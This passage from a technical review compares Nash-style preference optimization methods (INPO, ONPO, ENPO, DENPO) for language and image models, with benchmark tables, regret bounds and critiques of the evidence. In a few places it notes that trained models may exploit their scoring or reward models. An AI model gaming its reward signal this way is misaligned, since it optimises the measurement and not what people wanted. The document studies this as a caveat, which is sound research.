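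Starting with the fine-tuned Llama 3 model, INPO raised the average benchmark score from 55.5 to 60.0, compared with 59.5 for SPPO and 58.8 for iterative DPO. Almost all of INPO's gain came from TruthfulQA, which rose by 11.5 points, GSM8K, which rose by 7.4, and IFEval, which rose by 6.4. GPQA fell by 1.3. Zhang and colleagues suggest that preference training helps the model use knowledge it already has. They also credit the KL penalties in INPO and iterative DPO with preventing a loss of ability, but SPPO has no penalty toward the fixed starting model and scored between the two.

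With the Instruct model, the average hardly moved, from 57.8 to 57.9, although TruthfulQA rose by 6.2 points and IFEval fell by 5.0. All three methods lowered the IFEval score, by 4.6 to 6.1 points, so the loss is not specific to INPO. The tests do not show general damage, but a developer who needs exact instruction-following would notice the decline.

The ONPO paper reports similar results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral Instruct model on a slightly different set of six tests. The model's average score was 54.6 before INPO training and 54.4 after. Its GSM8K score fell from 49.5 to 46.3, and its TruthfulQA score rose from 59.7 to 64.7.

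### Do the leads hold up?

ONPO adds a second update to each round to anticipate the next opponent. To test it, Zhang and colleagues retrained the older methods, starting from the same fine-tuned Llama 3 model and using the same preference model as the INPO paper, but for five rounds instead of three. They also trained the Mistral model for three rounds.

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
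|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | Iterative DPO | 28.3 | 31.9 | 8.34 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | SPPO | 38.5 | 32.9 | 8.23 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | INPO | 44.2 | 37.0 | 8.28 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | ONPO | 48.6 | 36.4 | 8.40 |
| Mistral Instruct | Iterative DPO | 32.0 | 22.2 | 7.35 |
| Mistral Instruct | SPPO | 33.1 | 24.5 | 7.51 |
| Mistral Instruct | INPO | 35.3 | 25.3 | 7.46 |
| Mistral Instruct | ONPO | 42.8 | 29.7 | 7.68 |

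ONPO has the highest score in every column except Arena-Hard with Llama, where INPO is 0.6 points ahead. ONPO had some advantages in this comparison. Zhang and colleagues searched over five values of its step size, and its two updates together made three passes over each round's data. They gave all the methods the same prompts and number of rounds but did not report how many passes the older methods made, so some of ONPO's gain could come from extra training.

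The new Llama scores also differ from the old ones. SPPO gained 5.7 points on AlpacaEval and 3.7 on Arena-Hard, while INPO gained 1.6 on AlpacaEval and lost 0.8 on Arena-Hard. The two extra rounds may explain SPPO's improvement, but neither paper repeated its runs, so variation between runs could also have contributed. The next table shows how far INPO leads the two older methods in each of the four experiments.

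| Experiment | Lead over iterative DPO, AlpacaEval | Lead over iterative DPO, Arena-Hard | Lead over SPPO, AlpacaEval | Lead over SPPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 fine-tuned, INPO paper | 14.1 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, INPO paper | 6.4 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 fine-tuned, ONPO paper | 15.9 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Mistral Instruct, ONPO paper | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

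INPO leads in all sixteen comparisons, which is better evidence for it than any single score. The size of its advantage is much less certain. Its largest leads over SPPO on both benchmarks came from the experiment that introduced INPO, and the other three leads on AlpacaEval average 3.5 points. If each method's Arena-Hard score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.8. The original 8.6-point lead over SPPO would then be hard to attribute to chance, while the 0.8-point lead with Mistral could easily be noise. The ONPO paper cites the cost and carbon emissions of repeated training as the reason for omitting error bars.

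These experiments are also not independent, because they share the preference model, the GPT-4 judge and most of their authors. If the judge favours INPO's style of answer, all the leads are too large. Human ratings of the same answers would be a useful check, but neither paper includes them.

### Matches between trained models

INPO's theory concerns how a model performs against its strongest possible opponent, and a benchmark with a fixed opponent does not test this. A model could improve against the fixed opponent while moving away from equilibrium, as with "always A" in the three-response game.

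Liu and colleagues came closer to the right test by comparing models from their Qwen2 runs, which lasted up to 42 rounds, head to head. The training prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public data set. The current model generated five answers to each prompt, an 8-billion-parameter preference model compared every pair of answers, and the best and worst became the training pair. For the test, they used AlpacaEval's instructions but kept their own preference model as the judge, so these win rates are not AlpacaEval scores.

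INPO was tested with η = 0.002 and η = 0.01; the larger value gives smaller steps. The best model from the η = 0.002 run won 73.7% of comparisons with the starting model, 66.2% with a DPO model and 66.5% with an IPO model. The DPO and IPO models had only one round of training on the full set of prompts, so INPO's wins over them partly reflect its longer training.

The matches also give a lower bound on each model's duality gap in the unregularized game. The gap is 2w − 1, where w is the highest win rate any possible rival could achieve against the model, and the best rival in the experiment can have a win rate of at most w.

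| Model | Strongest rival tested | Rival's win rate | Duality gap is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | INPO, η = 0.01 | 77.0% | 0.54 |
| DPO | COMAL | 70.6% | 0.41 |
| IPO | COMAL | 68.8% | 0.38 |
| Iterative IPO | COMAL | 55.9% | 0.12 |
| INPO, η = 0.01 | COMAL | 55.2% | 0.10 |
| INPO, η = 0.002 | COMAL | 51.3% | 0.03 |
| COMAL | none won more than half | below 50% | 0 |

The test has 805 instructions, which gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the last two rows are too close to separate. The low values for INPO and COMAL are encouraging, but they are not estimates of the gap. Estimating it would require training a new model specifically to beat the finished one, and none of the INPO, ONPO or COMAL experiments did this.

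INPO with η = 0.01 won 77.0% of comparisons against the starting model, and INPO with η = 0.002 won 73.7%. But when the two INPO models were compared directly, the one with η = 0.002 won 53.8%. A developer who tested only against the starting model would therefore have chosen the model that loses the direct match. If each model had a single Bradley–Terry strength, the results against the starting model would predict a win rate of only 45.5% for η = 0.002 in the direct match. The mismatch is about two and a half standard errors. The results do not form a cycle, and the mismatch could arise from averaging over different prompts even if the judge's preferences on each prompt were transitive.

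The results also depend on when training stops. By the end of the run, the win rate of INPO with η = 0.002 against the starting model had fallen from 73.7% to 68.6%. Its final model beat iterative IPO's final model in only 50.9% of comparisons, while its best model beat iterative IPO's best in 55.3%. COMAL's final model beat INPO's in 56.8% of comparisons, although their best models were almost equal. COMAL's clearest advantage in this experiment was therefore that it kept its gains for longer.

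### INPO's update in image models

*Towards General Preference Alignment*, from May 2026, applies INPO's update to diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Because the probability of a finished image is too hard to compute, the method, Diff.-NPO, replaces the log-probability ratio between two models with the difference in how accurately they predict the noise at a randomly chosen step.

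Diff.-NPO keeps the weighted mix of the reference and current policies from h_t but replaces the squared loss with DPO's logistic loss, −log σ(β h_t), where β is a scale factor. When τ = η, the current policy drops out of h_t and the method becomes online DPO. For each prompt, the model generates eight images, and five automatic scoring models rank them. The images with the best and worst average ranks form the training pair.

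The experiments used two text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, with three sets of test prompts. Diff.-NPO's average win rate against the original model was between 72.6% and 78.9%, which was 1.5 to 5.0 percentage points higher than online DPO's for every combination of model and prompt set. The same scoring models were used to select the training images and to calculate these win rates, so the test cannot show whether the image model learned to exploit the scoring models.

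With SDXL, Diff.-NPO's improvement came mainly from scores for human preference and visual appeal. It did less well on CLIP, one of the five scoring models, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. Its CLIP win rate was lower than online DPO's on all three prompt sets. On one of them it won only 45.8% of comparisons with the original SDXL, so by this measure training had made the images less faithful to their prompts.

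Mixing the two policies helped. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the best overall results were at τ = η/2, where the average score on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, was 0.89, compared with 0.69 for online DPO. The scores did not rise and fall smoothly as the ratio changed, since the ImageReward score at τ = η/3, the ratio in the INPO experiments, was 0.78, lower than at η/2 or η/9.

INPO's squared loss did clearly worse than the logistic loss in these experiments. On one set of prompts, for example, the CLIP win rate was 54.8% with the squared loss and 60.3% with the logistic loss. *Towards General Preference Alignment* attributes this to the scoring models, which always put the higher-ranked image first, whereas INPO's proof requires the winner to be drawn at random with the oracle's probabilities. This cannot be the full explanation, because Zhang and colleagues also used fixed verdicts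 when they trained on the best and worst of eight responses, and the squared loss worked well for their language models. The image results therefore support INPO's use of two policies to anchor each step, but not its choice of loss.

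## Limited exploration and large steps

INPO's convergence theorems cover only exact updates, and Zhang and colleagues left the analysis of finite samples to future work. The gap matters because INPO draws both responses in every pair from the current policy, so training provides no information about a much better response if it is too rare to appear in the sample.

In June 2026, Nan and colleagues proved that this can delay INPO's progress for an exponentially long time. They also designed a method that searches for such responses and tested a simplified version on a language model.

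### A better response that never appears

The example has one prompt and three responses, D, E and F. D always beats E, E always beats F, and D and F tie. For any τ up to about 0.09, the reference policy almost always answers E and gives D and F a probability of e^(−1/(4τ)) each. At τ = 0.05, that is 0.7% each, while the Nash policy of the regularized game gives D 77%, E 9% and F 14%.

Exact updates would quickly move the policy toward D. At η = 0.1, the first update makes D about as likely as E. But if the trainer works from samples and every response in the first round happens to be E, the two responses in each pair are identical. Then h_t is zero under any policy, so every policy has the same loss. In the proof, the trainer may break this tie by keeping the reference policy. Gradient descent would also keep it, because the gradient is zero. The second round therefore starts from the same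 policy, with the same small chance of sampling D.

A round of n pairs contains 2n responses, so the chance that D or F appears at least once is at most 4n · e^(−1/(4τ)). Adding this up over T + 1 rounds gives the result of Nan and colleagues, their Proposition 3.2. If

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · e^(1/(4τ))

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, INPO's duality gap stays above a constant in every round, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

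The constant in their proof is 2τ · KL(π_ref ‖ π⋆), which is 0.24 at τ = 0.05 and 0.09 at τ = 0.01. This constant underestimates the gap because the proof uses only the Nash policy as an opponent. "Always D" beats the reference policy almost every time and has a KL penalty of only 1/4, so the true gap is close to 0.5 however small τ is.

The table shows how quickly the exponential grows. The last column gives the total number of pairs, over all rounds, for which the theorem guarantees failure with 95% probability.

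| τ | e^(1/(4τ)) | Pairs covered by the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 150 | 1 |
| 0.01 | about 7 × 10^10 | 900 million |
| 0.00167 (INPO experiments) | about 10^65 | about 10^63 |

At τ = 0.05 the theorem doesn't matter in practice, because a few hundred pairs would almost certainly include D. At τ = 0.01, a run with 60,000 pairs would have about a 3-in-a-million chance of sampling D or F.

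The policies INPO can choose from in this example include the Nash policy and a long sequence of exact mirror-descent updates leading toward it, so a more flexible model would not help. INPO fails only because it never collects the data needed to distinguish these policies.

### How much the worst case says about real models

In the example, D becomes rarer as τ falls because Nan and colleagues chose a probability for D that shrinks with τ. With a fixed reference policy, the chance of sampling D in the first round does not depend on τ, so the exponential does not mean that lowering τ makes a given response harder to find.

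Whether missing D matters depends on τ. If D starts out much rarer than e^(−0.5/τ), the penalty keeps it rare even in the Nash policy, as it does with rare tricks that fool the oracle, so a trainer who never finds D loses little. With a smaller τ, responses that start out rarer can become common in the Nash policy, but sampling from the current policy does not find them any sooner.

The example also leaves out anything that might lead a language model to D gradually. Its three responses have nothing in common, so comparisons among copies of E give no information about D. Two long answers from a real model almost always differ, and training on a comparison between them also changes the probability of similar answers that the model did not generate. If the better response is clearer or more complete than usual, training on slightly clearer answers may make it common enough to sample in a later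 round. This is less likely to work if the better response requires an unusual idea and the oracle would not prefer any partial version of it.

So a general finite-sample guarantee for INPO can avoid the exponential only with an assumption about what the model learns about unsampled responses from sampled ones. The result does not imply that INPO will fail on any particular model.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) offers a partial counterpoint. It studies a learner that estimates preferences from its data and samples from the policy that is best under those estimates, with no deliberate exploration. With general preferences and a KL penalty, the learner's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. This works because every policy that could be optimal stays within a bounded probability ratio of the reference policy, so ordinary sampling eventually reaches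 the responses that an optimal policy would favor. But that ratio can be exponential in 1/τ, and Nan and colleagues point out that the regret bound still contains such a factor. In the greedy sampling paper's experiments, greedy sampling did about as well as methods with more elaborate sampling.

### Searching for informative opponents

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) had already studied the same problem for DPO. Its method, XPO, draws one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, and adds a term to DPO's loss that makes the reference policy's responses less likely. This pushes the model toward responses it would otherwise rarely generate. The analysis relies on a scalar reward, so it does not apply to general preferences. Even with a reward, *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) gives a lower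 bound suggesting that this kind of sampling explores poorly when the KL penalty is weak and the reference policy fits human preferences badly.

Nan and colleagues' method, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), changes both the loss and the sampling. The new loss term has the opposite sign to XPO's and rewards the new policy for giving high probability to fresh samples from the current policy, as supervised fine-tuning does with good examples. Averaged over many samples, this is equivalent to a penalty on KL(π_t ‖ π), so the term makes the steps smaller and does not help find new responses.

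A second policy, the explorer, does the searching. After each update, ENPO looks for a rival policy π' that agrees with the new policy on the pairs collected so far but disagrees with it elsewhere, and for an explorer ν that would expose the disagreement. With d(y) = log[π_{t+1}(y)/π'(y)], it chooses ν and π' to maximize

[average of d(y) over π_t − average of d(y) over ν]² / (λ + sum over past rounds of the average of [d(y) − d(y')]²)

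where λ is a positive constant and the sum in the denominator runs over the stored pairs. In the example, if the data contain only E, that sum is zero for every rival. Using the reference policy as the explorer again would make the numerator zero. Using the Nash policy as both the rival and the explorer makes it about 39 at τ = 0.05, and 77% of the explorer's responses would then be D. ENPO therefore leaves the reference policy after one uninformative round, whereas INPO might stay there indefinitely.

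### What the guarantee costs

ENPO's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, and it depends on τ polynomially, roughly as 1/τ², instead of exponentially. The bound also contains a coverage factor, which measures how well a single sampling distribution can cover the response pairs that all the available policies might produce. This factor is at most 9 with three responses, but it could be enormous for a language model.

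The constants are also very large. In the three-response example at τ = 0.05, the bound on the average regret stays above one half for more than 10^14 rounds, even with the smallest possible coverage factor. INPO would almost certainly find D within a few hundred pairs. ENPO's advantage is therefore in how the bound scales as τ shrinks, and the theorem gives no useful estimate of how long to train.

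ENPO also loses INPO's main efficiency gain, because pairs drawn from two different policies require estimated win rates. Comparing every stored response with t fresh ones takes t²(t + 1) oracle queries in round t, or 1,100 in round 10 and about a million in round 100. Nan and colleagues did not try to minimize this number and leave reducing it to future work.

They describe another version, Bonus-Explorer ENPO, whose regret grows only logarithmically and lacks the exponential factor. But it must fit an explicit model of the preferences and solve a complete regularized game in every round, which INPO and ENPO both avoid.

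### A version for language models

Direct ENPO (DENPO) replaces the search over policies with ordinary training. For each prompt, it takes one response from an earlier version of the learner and one from the explorer, and estimates each one's win rate against the same four responses from the current model. The target for h_t is the difference between the two estimates, divided by η. The loss also includes the likelihood term.

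The explorer is a second language model, which DENPO trains with a DPO-style loss to favour responses that the latest update made more likely. In closed form, its target is

ν(y) ∝ π_t(y) · [π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)]^(1/b)

where b is the weight on staying close to π_t. At b = 0.5, a response that became twice as likely in the update is four times as likely under the explorer, before rescaling. The explorer thus looks further along the direction in which the learner has just moved.

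This is a much weaker kind of exploration than ENPO's. In the example with D, E and F, if the data contain only E, nothing leads DENPO's explorer to try D, and the likelihood term pushes it further toward E. DENPO would therefore get stuck in the same game that Nan and colleagues used to criticize INPO. The regret guarantee applies to ENPO but not to DENPO, so support for DENPO has to come from its experiments.

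### Larger steps on Llama 3

Nan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for three rounds with INPO, DENPO and XPO, using 20,000 prompts per round. For INPO and DENPO they tried four values of η, starting at 0.0075, close to the 0.005 in the original INPO experiments. They ran each setting three times, which few other experiments in this area have done, and the table gives the mean and standard deviation. In the table, GPT-4 Turbo is the judge for AlpacaEval and the smaller GPT-4o mini is the judge for Arena-Hard.

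| η | τ | INPO, AlpacaEval 2.0 | DENPO, AlpacaEval 2.0 | INPO, Arena-Hard | DENPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0075 | 0.0025 | 45.8 ± 0.5 | 44.3 ± 0.8 | 50.8 ± 1.9 | 50.7 ± 2.1 |
| 0.00375 | 0.0025 | 44.2 ± 1.8 | 45.5 ± 0.9 | 48.6 ± 2.0 | 53.1 ± 2.2 |
| 0.001875 | 0.00125 | 39.6 ± 1.8 | 47.5 ± 2.1 | 38.7 ± 2.4 | 51.4 ± 3.0 |
| 0.0009375 | 0.000625 | 26.8 ± 1.6 | 47.9 ± 1.5 | 17.7 ± 5.4 | 55.1 ± 2.2 |

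Before training, the model scored 28.6 on AlpacaEval and 36.4 on Arena-Hard. At the smallest η, INPO lowered the model's scores on every benchmark in every run, while DENPO reached its highest scores, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The two methods are closer when each uses its best setting. DENPO's best AlpacaEval score is 2.1 points above INPO's, about 2.3 standard errors, and its lead on Arena-Hard is 4.3 points, about 2.6 standard errors. With three runs per setting, these leads are only suggestive. The AlpacaEval lead is much clearer when GPT-4o mini is the judge, at 4.6 points. But INPO did best at the largest η in the sweep, so an even larger value might have raised its score.

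Scores also vary when only the random seed changes. INPO's standard deviation on AlpacaEval is 0.5 points at the largest η and between 1.6 and 1.8 at the others. On Arena-Hard, it rises from 1.9 to 5.4 as η shrinks. These estimates are rough because, with three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

The sweep changed τ as well as the step size. While η fell to an eighth of its starting value, τ fell to a quarter of its own, and the smaller τ weakened the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The ratio τ/η doubled from 1/3 to 2/3 after the first row, so the exponent on the current policy in the exact update fell from 2/3 to 1/3. The runs with small η were therefore closer to the greedy best reply in two ways, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

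### Why INPO collapsed

The oracle was Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model whose preferences cannot form cycles, so the collapse is unlikely to have come from overshooting around one. It more likely came from fitting the loss or exploiting the reward model. The reward model's scores would help distinguish these two causes, since a policy that had learned to exploit it would score well.

INPO's targets are large enough to make a fitting problem plausible. The target gap between winner and loser, 1/(2η), rises from 67 nats at the largest η to 533 at the smallest. Because the loss fixes only this gap, a model could reach 533 nats by lowering the loser's log-probability by 600 and the winner's by 67, and the lost probability would go to text the oracle had never judged. DENPO's likelihood term discourages this directly by rewarding the model for keeping its own recent responses likely.

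DENPO's targets are also smaller on average than INPO's at the same η. Suppose its two candidates and four comparison responses are equally good on average, and the oracle ranks all six consistently. In a third of cases, both candidates beat the same comparison responses, so the target is zero, and the average target is two-thirds of INPO's. INPO, by contrast, was trained on the best and worst of eight responses and only on the 70% of pairs with the widest reward margins.

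These differences could explain DENPO's stability without any benefit from exploration. Two other results also suggest that exploration may not have helped. At η = 0.0075, where both methods are stable, DENPO did no better than INPO. XPO, which was designed to explore under a scalar reward, scored 40.8 on AlpacaEval, five points below INPO at its best setting, though Nan and colleagues ran XPO at only one setting. The most useful further test would be INPO with the likelihood term but no explorer, because the experiment always changed the two together.

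### Matching the computing time

DENPO trains two models per round, so comparing it with INPO after the same number of rounds favours DENPO. In the runs where Nan and colleagues tracked resource use, a round of DENPO took 15.9 GPU-hours and 311 optimizer steps, compared with 7.2 GPU-hours and 109 steps for INPO. Both methods generated eight responses per prompt, and DENPO used slightly fewer oracle queries (8, compared with 10 for INPO).

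To compensate, they continued one INPO run to six rounds, which brought its total to 45.9 GPU-hours, against 47.9 for three rounds of DENPO.

| Model, single run | GPU-hours | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o mini | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO after six rounds | 45.9 | 45.6 | 37.8 | 6.66 | 33.8 |
| INPO, best earlier checkpoint | under 45.9 | 54.0 | 45.2 | 7.08 | 51.8 |
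| DENPO after three rounds | 47.9 | 57.9 | 46.5 | 7.08 | 54.0 |

The extra rounds made INPO worse, so the comparison at six rounds exaggerates DENPO's advantage. INPO's best checkpoint is 1.2 points behind DENPO on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and 2.2 behind on Arena-Hard, and both differences are within the usual variation between single runs. Only DENPO's 3.8-point lead with GPT-4o mini as judge is clearly larger than that. More rounds may also be a poor use of INPO's extra computing time, since the same GPU-hours could go to more prompts per round or to runs with a larger η.

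The case for DENPO is stronger when the main constraint is the number of responses and oracle queries. At its best setting, DENPO's average scores over three runs were higher on all four measures after two rounds than INPO's were after three. It had used 320,000 responses and 320,000 oracle queries, compared with INPO's 480,000 responses and 600,000 queries.
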